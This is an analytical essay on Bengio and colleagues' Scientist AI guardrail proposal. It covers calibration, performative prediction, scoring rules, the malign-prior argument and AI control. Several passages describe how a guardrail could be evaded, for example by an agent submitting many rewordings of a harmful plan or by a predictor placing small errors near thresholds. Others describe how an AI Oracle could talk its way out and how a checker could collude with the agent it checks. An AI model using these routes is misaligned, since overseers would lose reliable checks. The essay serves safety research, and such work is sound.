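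The result is asymptotic, meaning that it describes what happens as data and computation grow without limit. It gives no rate of convergence, so developers cannot use it to calculate how much training would bring the failure rate below one in a million. Bengio and colleagues add that the error rate need not fall steadily.

It also holds only on average over queries. After any finite amount of training, there may be rare queries on which the Predictor is overconfident. Bengio and colleagues compare these to experiments that overturn an established scientific theory by testing new conditions. A guardrail that fails on one query in a million and handles ten million queries a day would fail about ten times a day. An agent that rewrote a harmful plan until one version passed would run into these failures more often than chance, and the paper does not cover adversarial queries.

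For decisions that depend on a threshold, they recommend a safety margin. If Q is always within δ of Pₙ, Pₙ is guaranteed to be below 0.01 only when Q is below 0.01 − δ. With δ = 0.004, Q has to be below 0.006. With δ = 0.01 or more, no value of Q is low enough, so a guardrail with this threshold has to block everything. A guardrail with a threshold of one in a million would therefore need δ to be smaller than one in a million.

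### Why a guardrail needs more than calibration

The usual check on a forecaster's probabilities is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if 30 per cent of the statements it rates at 30 per cent turn out to be true, and likewise for every other probability.

Suppose AI agents propose 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a guardrail blocks any action with an estimated probability of harm of 0.01 or more. A Predictor that returns 0.0001 every time is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one action in 10,000 is harmful. But the guardrail blocks nothing, so all 100 harmful actions are false negatives, meaning that the guardrail wrongly judges them safe. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold low enough to block one action blocks all 1,000,000.

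A second Predictor returns 0.08 for 1,000 of the actions, 80 of which are harmful. It returns about 0.00002 for the other 999,000, 20 of which are harmful. This Predictor is calibrated too, but now the guardrail stops 80 of the 100 harmful actions, along with 920 harmless ones.

The second Predictor has better resolution, meaning it gives higher probabilities to the events that happen. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) lists calibration and resolution as the two key components of the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. The first Predictor scores 0.000100 and the second 0.000094. Harm this rare contributes so little to the average that a guardrail that catches most of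 it scores almost the same as one that catches none.

The first Predictor could even be accurate by the 2026 definition. If nothing in the dataset distinguished the harmful actions from the harmless ones, the ideal posterior would also be 0.0001 for every action, and further training would not change the Predictor's answers. The guardrail in the 2026 paper measures how much releasing an answer, rather than withholding it, raises the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the odds). This does not solve the problem, because a Predictor that returned the same probability in both cases would show no increase.

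Guarantees that hold on average have a similar weakness. A Predictor could match a well-informed posterior on 99.99 per cent of the million actions, and the 100 it got wrong could be the harmful ones.

### How well current systems forecast

The 2026 paper reports no experiments, so the nearest evidence comes from language models that forecast real events. Their forecasts are a fair test of stated probabilities if the events were still undecided when the model's training data ended, because the data then cannot contain the outcome.

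*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that the models were often overconfident, especially about events they rated as likely. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was close to calibrated up to about 70 per cent, but above that, events happened much less often than it predicted. The wording of the request also affected calibration. When the researchers framed it as a story, two Claude Sonnet models gave a probability of about 50 per cent to events that happened 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI's o3 was less accurate than experts, with a Brier score of 0.135 compared with their 0.023.

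*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested language models on 300 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all resolved after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227, where lower is better, only slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time. The paper compares this with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, who typically score 0.15 to 0.20 on similar questions. The superforecasters' stated probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by only about 3 to 5 percentage points on average.

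The 2026 results are much better. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) asked seven model versions for the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win 24 hours before football matches. The average probabilities across the models broadly matched the results, with some deviations but no consistent bias. Opposite errors in individual models can cancel out in an average, so this is weaker evidence about any one model. The models also rated their confidence in each forecast. These ratings sorted the forecasts well, although they were not calibrated probabilities of being right. The outcome rated most likely happened 49.8 per cent of the time in the least confident group of forecasts and 73.1 per cent in the most confident. A guardrail could use a ranking like this to choose which cases to refer to a person.

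The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on that benchmark by July 2026. The top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from them (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system searches for current information, breaks questions into smaller ones and combines several models, so its score doesn't measure the accuracy of a single network's first answer. The institute's earlier update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress.

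Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in this comparison all come from a single exercise in 2024. The newest systems answered different questions, so the result depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty, which the institute agrees becomes less reliable over time. Some of the questions also come with a current market price. In a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) calculated that, after correcting for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had beaten that price. A system can therefore do well on these questions by staying close to the price, with little judgement of its own.

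The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by having people and bots forecast the same questions in the same season. Its score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome divided by the professional team's, so zero is a tie. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the team of the ten best bots averaged −20.03 against ten professional forecasters in the second quarter of 2025, which means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did. In summer 2026 they averaged −0.26, or about 0.3 per cent less, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

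These results make it much more plausible that a trained system can give reliable probabilities about politics, business or sport. Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and that researchers need to learn how far this success carries over to other kinds, such as conditional questions. A guardrail, however, has to estimate whether harm will follow if the agent takes an action, which is a conditional question. When the guardrail blocks the action, nobody finds out whether the estimate was right.

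The harms are also much rarer than the events in forecasting tournaments. Suppose a test asked about 300 events, each with a true probability of one in 1,000. There is about a three in four chance that none of them would happen. A Predictor that had given each event a probability of one in 10,000 would then look perfectly calibrated, even though it had understated the risk tenfold.

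## Whether either claim implies the other

Neither claim implies the other, since a Predictor with no goals can give bad answers and one that gives good answers can have goals. Bengio and colleagues expect the same training to make the Predictor both accurate and safe, which they call dual properties of one process, and it may well do so.

### No goals and bad answers

A Predictor that returns 0.5 for every question has no goals. It always gives the same answer, so its answers cannot depend on their effects. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such a Predictor is consequence-invariant. But it is useless as a guardrail because it never detects an increase in risk.

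More plausible Predictors have the same problem. Suppose a Predictor squares the odds that the ideal posterior gives. The ideal posterior gives a statement and its shuffled counterpart equal probabilities, and squaring the odds keeps them equal, so this Predictor is also consequence-invariant. But it is overconfident about likely and unlikely statements alike. A 5 per cent chance of harm, or odds of 1 to 19, becomes odds of 1 to 361, which is about 0.3 per cent. A guardrail that blocks actions at a 1 per cent risk would let this action through.

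The 2026 guardrail has the opposite weakness, because it measures the rise in the log-odds of harm. An overconfident Predictor that squared the odds would double every rise, making the guardrail stricter. An underconfident Predictor that took the square root of the odds would halve every rise, so the guardrail would let more harm through. The underconfident Predictor would have no more of a goal than the overconfident one.

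### Good answers that serve a goal

LawZero gives the example of a footballer who is playing for Brazil in the World Cup and also wants to predict the result. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then make his forecast come true by throwing the match. Anyone who checked only his forecasts would rate him highly.

The footballer wants to be right, but other goals would produce the same record. For example, he might have bet on the other team. A forecaster who wants influence has reason to be accurate most of the time, since people stop listening to a forecaster who is often wrong.

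*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of how to use predictive AI safely, lists several things that a capable language model might be internally, including a predictive model of the world, an agent that maximises its long-run predictive accuracy, and a deceptive agent trying to gain power. All three could do equally well on a test of prediction. The second might make a slightly worse forecast early on if doing so made later events easier to predict. The paper therefore assumes a predictor that makes each answer the best prediction it can, with no regard for later ones.

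Unlike the footballer, who can affect the match by playing in it, a Predictor can affect events only through what people do with its answers. For some questions, that is enough to influence the outcome.

### Two forecasts that both come true

Suppose a bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing this month as long as the published forecast of failure is below 50 per cent. A forecast of 50 per cent or more frightens depositors into withdrawing their money, which raises the chance of failure to 99 per cent. This is performative prediction, in which a forecast changes the chance of the event it forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) traces the concern about AI predictors to a 2017 paper by Armstrong and O'Rorke, and the term to Perdomo and colleagues in 2020.

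| Published forecast | Chance of failure after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.130 |
| 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.068 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.010 |

Two of these forecasts, 0.10 and 0.99, are exactly right once published. Such forecasts are called fixed points. Accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

Squared error does favour the forecast that starts the run. When a forecast p is exactly right, its expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is smallest when the outcome is nearly certain. The forecast that starts the run therefore has about a ninth of the expected squared error of the one that doesn't. Even a forecast of 0.75, which is wrong by 24 percentage points, scores better than the accurate forecast of 0.10.

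Suppose developers test two versions of a Predictor that did equally well on old data, each on 100 banks of this kind. The first version publishes 0.10 every time, and about 10 of its banks fail. The second publishes 0.99, and about 99 of its banks fail. The developers keep the second version because its errors are smaller. If they repeat this kind of selection often enough, they will end up with Predictors that make the world easier to predict, even though no developer wanted a bank run and neither network needed a goal. Bengio and colleagues' ban on training signals that depend on consequences forbids choosing a version this way.

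### What scoring rules reward

A different score would not solve the problem. People normally reward honest forecasts with strictly proper scoring rules, such as squared error and the logarithmic score. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster with no influence on events gets the best expected score only by reporting exactly what it believes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens under any such rule when the forecaster's belief about the event depends on the forecast it makes.

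They use a bank as an example too, but one that responds more smoothly. If a newspaper's AI gives a run the probability p, the chance of a run becomes

p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The second term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these three forecasts are fixed points. Their expected squared errors are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A forecast of 1 has a lower expected squared error, 0.054, because it raises the chance of a run to 0.946. The forecast with the best score is therefore wrong, and it also makes a run more likely than any other forecast would.

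The problem can arise even when there is only one fixed point. Suppose the bank's chance of failure is 0.2 plus half the published forecast. The only fixed point is 0.4, where the expected squared error is 0.24. A forecast of 0 lowers the chance of failure to 0.2 and the expected squared error to 0.20. A forecaster who wants the best score will therefore announce that the bank cannot fail, even though it has a one in five chance of failing.

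Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this can happen under every strictly proper rule. For any honest forecast that rules nothing out, there is a world in which it is the only fixed point and some other forecast still scores better. The proof begins with a world that makes every forecast come true. Some honest forecasts have higher expected scores than others, so the forecaster would move to a higher-scoring one. The proof then adds a slight pull on the outcome back towards the original forecast. The new forecast is no longer quite honest, but it still scores better if the pull is weak enough.

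They also show that such worlds are typical. If the world's response is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth distribution, the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly zero. In 948 simulated worlds with five possible outcomes, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it led to was 0.10.

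The error is smaller when the forecaster has less influence. Suppose a yes-or-no question is scored by squared error, and moving the forecast by one percentage point moves the chance of the event by at most L percentage points. The best-scoring forecast is then wrong by at most 50L percentage points. In the last example L is 0.5, so the limit is 25 percentage points, and the actual error is 20.

For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. But the penalty for a given mistake then varies enormously across the probability scale, so a network trained with such a rule might learn to predict precisely near 2/3 but imprecisely near 1/2. Even this rule would reward some fixed points more than others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. A reply under the forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting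 fixed points* concludes more generally that only strictly proper rules reward honesty when forecasts have no influence, and that every such rule rewards dishonesty in some world where forecasts do have influence.

Oesterheld and colleagues then describe training methods that avoid the problem by holding the world's response fixed while they improve the forecast, then updating the response and repeating. For the bank in the table, a first forecast of 0.3 leads to a 0.1 chance of failure, so the next forecast is 0.1, and it stays there. A first forecast of 0.6 leads to a 0.99 chance of failure, and the forecast then stays at 0.99. These methods don't favor a run, but they can still cause one if the first forecast is high enough. A series of Scientist AIs, each trained on records that include the effects of the previous one, would resemble this procedure.

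Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in the later paper *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, change the question by considering forecasts conditional on a variable through which the forecast affects the outcome. For example, if a forecast can hurt a bank only by causing withdrawals, the bank's chance of failure at a given level of withdrawals does not depend on the forecast. They show that this makes the question well defined, but that the usual scoring rules still fail to produce correct forecasts without further conditions.

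*Joint Scoring Rules* covers a related case, in which someone asks a forecaster what each possible action would lead to and then chooses one. A forecaster whose goal is accuracy will steer this person towards the action with the most predictable result. The paper proposes having several forecasters compete so that one can gain only what another loses, which removes their incentive to influence the choice.

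### Leaving the choice to the scaffold

Bengio and colleagues respond by taking the choice away from the Predictor. The scaffold does not simply ask how likely the bank is to fail. It asks how likely the bank would be to fail if the scaffold published 0.10, and likewise for other numbers. In their notation, each of these questions has the form

Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

where Q̃ is the released forecast and "do" means that someone sets it to q from outside. This differs from learning that somebody has published q. Forecasters usually publish high numbers about weak banks, so a high published forecast is evidence that a bank was already in trouble. Setting the number from outside removes this evidence and leaves only the effect of publication. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that a "do" statement change the Predictor's estimates of the future but not of the past. To teach the Predictor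 the difference, they suggest deliberately creating small opportunities for forecasts to affect events and adding the results to the dataset.

For the bank in the table, the right answer is 0.10 if the scaffold publishes 0.10 and 0.99 if it publishes 0.99. The prior and the data determine both answers, so the Predictor doesn't choose between them. The scaffold then finds both fixed points, the values of q at which the Predictor's answer equals q, and picks one under its audited criteria, for example the safer one.

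This is a good answer to the scoring problem, since nothing rewards the Predictor for the fixed point that the scaffold releases. But it depends on accurate answers to the "do" questions. Suppose the Predictor mistakenly estimates that publishing any forecast would start a run on the bank. The scaffold then finds only one fixed point, 0.99, and publishes it. The bank fails, as predicted, and nobody discovers that publishing 0.10 would have been harmless. An inaccurate Predictor can therefore do the same harm as a saboteur, even though it has no goal.

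The guardrail might prevent this if the designers have listed bank failures as a harm. If the Predictor correctly gives a 10 per cent chance of failure when the scaffold publishes nothing, releasing the prediction of 0.99 raises the log-odds of failure by 6.8. Any sensible threshold would block that release. The guardrail would not protect against harms that nobody listed.

Sometimes there is no fixed point. Suppose the government rescues the bank whenever the forecast is one half or more, and otherwise does nothing. The chance of failure is 0.2 with a rescue and 0.8 without one, so publishing any forecast would make it wrong. Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold choose the forecast closest to the resulting chance of failure. Here that is about 0.5, which would still be wrong by about 30 percentage points. Publishing nothing seems better. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a fixed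 point always exists if the world responds to forecasts without sudden jumps. They also suggest using such a predictor only where there is exactly one fixed point and it is desirable.

### A strategist inside the posterior

The goals discussed so far would belong to the forecaster, but a goal can also belong to an agent in one of the theories the forecaster uses to explain its data. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised this possibility for the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior. This prior gives weight to every computer program that could have produced the data and, like the prior in the 2025 design, halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length.

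The argument is roughly that a short program can specify the laws of an entire universe, where intelligent beings may evolve if the program runs for long enough. These beings could work out that people elsewhere make decisions using the universal prior, and that they can influence those decisions through the program's output. So they would produce output that matches the data perfectly until an important decision comes up, and then change it to get the decision they want.

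*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* uses an analogy from programming to explain why the shortest program might work in such a strange way. Imagine a long-winded language with good security features and one command that runs code written in a more compact language. The shortest program for almost any task will use that command and lose the security features. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts what a person types next might simulate the person, the whole Earth or the whole universe, and a simulated universe can contain other agents.

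A small calculation shows how this could affect a guardrail. Suppose two theories fit every record equally well. One is ordinary science. The other contains a strategist and is three bits shorter, so its prior probability is eight times as high and its posterior probability is 8/9. Under ordinary science, a proposed action has a 9 per cent chance of causing harm. Under the other theory, the strategist wants people to take the action, and the chance of harm is practically zero. Averaging the two chances, weighted by the ideal posterior, gives 1 per cent, so a guardrail that blocks actions at 2 per cent would let this one through.

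The Predictor in this example has no goals. It weighs theories by their prior and their fit to the data, and it is still consequence-invariant. If the strategist theory is false, the accuracy claim fails because the ideal posterior is wrong about the world. More data of the same kind would not help, since both theories predict it equally well.

Bengio and colleagues argue in an appendix that the posterior can contain a model of a malicious agent of this sort without being one. They add that if a theory with such an agent in it came to dominate, people could find it by asking the Predictor to explain the data. They also argue that a posterior that gives weight to a malicious agent will assign a high probability to the harm that agent might do, which makes the guardrail stricter.

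The first point is correct, and it is enough to defend the non-agency claim. The second is strong when the Predictor matches the posterior exactly. Anyone who asked whether a strategist had produced the data would get the answer 8/9 and could shut the system down, but they would first have to think of the question or see the strategist in an explanation. The third point works for a theory with a saboteur at a chemical plant, because that theory predicts an accident, but not in the calculation above, where the strategist theory predicts that all will be well and so makes the guardrail more lenient.

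The 2026 paper also requires every future event to follow the same causal mechanism as some past event. This excludes a theory in which the laws of nature change on the day of an important decision. It does not obviously exclude one in which the laws stay the same and a strategist waits for the right moment.

It is unclear how seriously to take Christiano's argument. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes a natural objection that its author once found convincing. If the universal prior reasons correctly and concludes that we probably live in someone's simulation, then we should believe it too, and nobody has been attacked. The author has since become somewhat more sympathetic to Christiano. A commenter on the post, who still rejects the argument, adds that no machine can run the universal prior in full, and that the argument may not apply to the approximation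 a real system would use. A neural network with limited computing power might never represent a theory that simulates a universe.

The dispute largely depends on how much longer theories with strategists are than ordinary scientific ones. If they are 20 bits longer, they start out about a million times less probable, and they stay that way if both kinds fit the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues expect mechanisms that could support an elaborate harmful plan to take up only a small part of a broad prior. That is plausible, but they don't estimate the lengths.

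*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a version of the problem that doesn't depend on simulated universes. Suppose someone asks a language model to continue a web page that reports a scientific breakthrough from several years in the future. By then, a malign AI may have written many such pages. If so, a good predictor would produce what a malign AI would write, and the user might not notice. The paper compares trusting this output to trusting a person who is doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence. Its main remedy is to ask for predictions of people doing the work in a world without such AIs.

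A Scientist AI is better defended against this than a language model. If someone asks whether a compound is safe, the Predictor estimates whether it is safe, and treats an AI's statement that it is safe only as something that AI said. But Bengio and colleagues also argue that a good Predictor keeps the abilities of a language model. A user could ask it for the probability of each possible next word on the future web page, pick a word, and repeat. The finished page could advance the plans of the AI whose writing was predicted, even if every probability was accurate and the Predictor had no goals.

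### Exact agreement and near agreement

If the Predictor matches the ideal posterior on every question it can answer, it is consequence-invariant, because the ideal posterior is consequence-invariant (Proposition 5.3). Exact agreement also leaves no room to choose an answer for its effects, since the prior and the data fix every answer. Even a network with a hidden goal in its weights would have to give the same answers as a calculation without goals. Consequence-invariance does not imply accuracy, however, as the Predictor that always returns 0.5 shows.

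No real network will match the posterior exactly. If every answer is within δ of the posterior, then the answers to a question and to its shuffled version differ by at most 2δ, since the posterior gives them the same value. For example, a Predictor that is always within one percentage point of the posterior can favour one outcome over its counterpart by at most two points on any question.

Small deviations from the ideal probability add up. Suppose the marker from the random-walk example takes 10,000 steps, moving right each time with the probability the Predictor forecasts, and the ideal probability is always 0.50. If the Predictor always publishes 0.51, the marker ends up on average 200 steps to the right, with a standard deviation of 100, and has about a 98 per cent chance of finishing to the right of its starting point. The Predictor could also hold the marker near a target by publishing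 0.51 when the marker is to the left of it and 0.49 when it is to the right. In the long run, the marker's average distance from the target would be about 25 steps. Every forecast would be within one percentage point of the ideal, and the forecasts would be perfectly calibrated against the outcomes.

Thresholds can also turn a small error into a large effect. Suppose a guardrail blocks actions with at least a 1 per cent risk of harm, and the ideal posterior gives an action 1.01 per cent. A Predictor that returns 0.99 per cent is off by 0.02 of a percentage point, but the action goes ahead. A Predictor with a goal would only need to change its answers slightly near the threshold to affect which actions go ahead. A safety margin would stop this only if the developers knew how large the error could be.

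Bengio and colleagues show that accuracy leads to safety in the limit. As training brings the Predictor closer to the posterior, the risk from the guarded system approaches the risk it would have with the ideal posterior. If that risk is acceptable, so is the risk in the limit. Their argument assumes that the guardrail's decisions converge along with the probabilities. This can fail for a case exactly on the threshold, where a tiny error can change the decision. People will only ever use Predictors that have not reached the limit, and the result does not cover those.

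For those Predictors, the pattern of the errors matters as well as their size. Two Predictors could each be wrong by one percentage point on all 10,000 forecasts of the marker. If the first is too high or too low at random, its errors mostly cancel, and the marker's expected final position is usually within a few steps of the start. If the second is always too high, it moves the marker 200 steps on average. A training objective that adds up the squared distances from the ideal posterior gives both Predictors the same score.

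## Which safety arguments need which claim

A safety argument depends on the accuracy claim or the non-agency claim if it fails without that claim. Without the accuracy claim, the Predictor has no goals but could be wrong about anything, while a Predictor that is only known to be accurate gives answers good enough for their purpose but may have goals about what those answers cause.

The test is useful because "honesty" covers both claims. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, Bengio summed up his approach as building honesty into AI and getting safety from it. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues defines "honest" as calibrated, fair and non-strategic. Being calibrated is part of the accuracy claim and being non-strategic is part of the non-agency claim, so an argument from honesty could depend on either claim.

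### Arguments that need only the absence of goals

The best-known argument concerns self-preservation and power:

1. Staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal.
2. A capable agent will work this out and act on it.
3. The Predictor has no goals.
4. So it has no reason to resist being switched off or to gather resources.

The first two premises come from earlier work by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, which both the 2025 and 2026 papers cite. The argument does not depend on accuracy. A Predictor that put the probability of a flat Earth at 90 per cent would have no more reason to resist shutdown than a well-informed one. The argument fails without the third premise, even if the Predictor's answers are accurate.

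One objection is that accurate prediction is itself a goal, so a good enough forecaster might try to get more data and computers to improve its forecasts. Bengio and colleagues reply that training on a fixed dataset never rewards this, and that a Predictor without memory between queries would find it harder to carry out a long plan. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of two theories that fit all past observations equally well. A Scientist AI would average over both rather than seek an experiment to decide between them, as a human scientist would. These are good reasons to expect the third premise to hold, though they don't guarantee it for any particular network.

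Earlier researchers tried to manage without that premise. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) consider an "Oracle", an AI that can affect the world only through its answers. They assume that it wants to escape and that at least one of its possible answers would eventually get it released. They mention informal games in which one person played the Oracle and tried to talk another into letting it out, and succeeded surprisingly often. One of their two designs restricts the Oracle to a short list of answers that people know or strongly suspect to be safe. Each of the Predictor's answers is also short, a single number, but a user who asks thousands of questions receives thousands of numbers. Bengio and colleagues want to train the network inside the box, so that it probably never develops preferences, rather than try to contain a finished superintelligence.

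The argument about deception is similar. To deceive someone, a system has to choose an answer for its effect on what that person believes or does. The Predictor doesn't choose answers for their effects, so it doesn't deceive. The same argument covers flattery, because a flatterer chooses answers that will please.

The non-agency claim rules out lies but not false answers. The summary of a talk by Bengio (2025), *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, says that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie, and that people can trust it when it expresses high confidence. The first point follows from the non-agency claim, but the second needs the accuracy claim.

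The ELK in the talk's title stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out internally. Bengio and colleagues consider it only partly solved. The Explainer makes some of this knowledge explicit, but part of what the network has learned may not correspond to any sentence. A network could therefore detect signs of a poisoned well internally and still give a low probability of poison. This could happen without any motive, and the lack of a motive would not make the family safer.

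Collusion is the third case. A company might have one AI model check the actions of another. If the two had similar training, they might share a goal, and the checker might approve plans it should block. The argument that a Predictor would not collude has two premises. The first is that a checker sides with an agent only if it prefers the outcome the agent is after or wants something the agent can offer. The second is that the Predictor has no such preferences.

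Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that a Scientist AI's lack of ambitions makes it well suited to be a "safe and effective guardrail". The lack of ambitions supports "safe", at least in the sense that the guardrail will not collude with the agent it checks, but it doesn't support "effective", because an agent benefits just as much if the guardrail approves a harmful plan by mistake. If the guardrail wrongly approves one in 100 rewordings of a harmful plan, and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 100 rewordings has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one approved. The scaffold could limit this by counting rejected attempts.

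The same gap affects the design's division of labour between a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator, which assigns probabilities. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that only the estimator has to be neutral, because it will evaluate any misleading or self-serving arguments the generator produces. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover. But a verifier also has to detect bad proofs. A neutral estimator that often accepted bad arguments would be no protection, so this argument also requires the estimator to be accurate.

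### Mistakes, misuse and agents built from answers

LawZero's safety argument excludes honest mistakes, misuse, and agents that people build on top of the Predictor. All three can cause harm even if the Predictor has no goals. Greater accuracy reduces honest mistakes, but it also makes the Predictor more useful to someone misusing it, such as a poisoner.

It is also more useful as part of an agent. A program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player once someone adds a line of code that plays the top-rated move. Similarly, a company could ask the Predictor how likely each available action is to raise profits, carry out the best one, and repeat. This would create an agent that pursues profit, even though the Predictor inside it is unchanged and still disinterested.

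Bengio and colleagues accept this. They address the worry that a non-agentic system would be uncompetitive because it couldn't run experiments, gather information or use tools. They would put whatever agency the system needs into the scaffold, where people can inspect it. The system may use a tool, such as a database or a simulation, only when this reduces the error on the current question. The result may enter the Predictor only as context, and any new document must be contextualized first. If a trained component chooses which tools to call, its developers should train it to improve the Predictor's fit to the posterior, not to bring about effects in the world.

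These rules protect the Predictor from acquiring goals through tool use. They don't make the whole system safe, and the paper leaves the design of a full agent to later work.

### A dangerous plan from a system that wants nothing

Critics have argued that having no goals achieves less than it seems to. The online post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the proposal doesn't adequately address what would happen if it succeeded, and that it would have the same kind of alignment failures as agentic AI.

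This could happen when someone uses the Predictor to choose a plan. Suppose a health ministry wants to rid a valley of malaria. It lists 1,000 plans and asks the Predictor how likely each is to work. The highest probability, 97 per cent, is for spraying a pesticide that would also poison every well in the valley. The Predictor had no goal, and its answer was correct. But the ministry asked only about malaria, so by choosing the plan most likely to work, it selected for getting rid of malaria without regard to anything else.

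LawZero replies that the scaffold checks each of the Predictor's answers for harm before releasing it, as in the toxin example. LawZero describes the trained Predictor as neither a sycophant nor a schemer, but not a saint either, because it can estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle without caring about the principle.

For a public version, Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that two restrictions may be enough. Users could ask questions only in "fact mode", the form used for facts under contextualization. They also could not ask how agents would behave, so they could not ask what an expert chemist would do in their position to make LSD. Another copy of the system would filter out forbidden questions and any whose answers were likely to cause serious harm. Fornasiere and colleagues also expect access to need restriction and regulation.

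The ministry's question is about mosquitoes and chemicals, so it would satisfy both restrictions, and the harm filter would have to catch it. The filter works if the designers have listed mass poisoning as a harm and the Predictor estimates its probability accurately. LawZero's reply therefore answers the objection only if the accuracy claim is also true.

The objection goes too far in treating this failure as the same kind that agents produce. If the ministry asks whether the plan would poison the wells, a Predictor without goals has no reason to hide the danger, whereas an agent that wanted the ministry to adopt the plan would have one. The ministry still has to ask the right follow-up question, but that is a much easier problem than getting a truthful answer from an opponent.

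### The guardrail rule

The 2026 paper defines the guardrail for a harmful event H, which the designers choose. Let q be the answer that the scaffold is considering for the question "how likely is y, given x?", and let c be the context, which can include earlier queries. The guardrail calculates

Δ = logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃(y | x) = noprediction))

and counts a negative result as zero. Here logit(p) is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and Q̃ is the released answer. The first term is the log-odds of harm if the scaffold releases q, and the second is the log-odds if it releases nothing. The scaffold withholds the answer whenever Δ is at least α, a threshold the designers set.

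In the toxin example, the chance of harm after the answer was released was 30 per cent. If it would have been 1 per cent without the release, Δ is −0.85 − (−4.60) = 3.75, so releasing the answer multiplies the odds of harm by about 42.

Because the rule compares odds, it can block a tiny increase in the risk of a rare harm and allow a much larger increase in the risk of a common one. With α = 0.69, the guardrail blocks any answer whose release would at least double the odds of harm. It would block an answer that raised the risk of a disaster from one in a million to three in a million, but allow one that raised the risk of a more ordinary harm from 30 to 40 per cent, because that multiplies the odds by only 1.56. This makes sense for catastrophes but could be a poor rule for everyday harms.

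The rule also assumes that not answering is safe. Someone whose child has just swallowed a cleaning product needs an answer, and withholding one could be the worst option. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis, and that a guardrail for an agent's actions needs a safe default action. They also acknowledge that choosing H is a hard ethical question, and say that a definition of harm that held up under strong optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

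The guardrail argument needs the accuracy claim. If both estimates are accurate enough for the threshold, the guardrail withholds what it should, even if the network has goals. But the guardrail can fail if the estimates are badly wrong, even if the network has no goals. The absence of goals still gives a reason to expect that the errors won't fall exactly where a saboteur would want them. The main safety theorem in the 2026 paper develops this idea.

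### Trusting the most worried plausible theory

Even a perfectly computed posterior can underestimate a danger if it gives little weight to the true theory. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for a guardrail that accounts for this. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Averaging their forecasts of harm could underestimate the risk, but acting on the highest forecast is safe because the true risk can't exceed it. Real theories are not equally plausible, so the guardrail also needs a cutoff for how implausible a theory must be before its forecast can be ignored.

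Suppose three theories predict whether a new procedure at a chemical plant will cause a leak.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of a leak | Posterior × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.020 |

The average forecast, weighted by the posterior, is 6.2 per cent. A guardrail that blocked actions at 8 per cent would allow the procedure, which would be a mistake if B were true.

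Bengio and colleagues offer two more cautious rules. The first picks the theory with the largest product in the last column, here B, and uses its forecast of 10 per cent. Their Proposition 3.3 shows that, after enough data, the true chance of harm is never higher than the forecast this rule uses. This holds because the true theory eventually has the highest posterior. The theory the rule picks then has no larger a posterior than the true theory but at least as large a product, so its forecast of harm must be at least as high.

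The result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the theories are distinct and countable, and that the true theory has a prior above zero. It does not specify how much data is enough. If C is the true theory in the example, the rule's 10 per cent is still too low, and the plant would need more observations before the guarantee applied.

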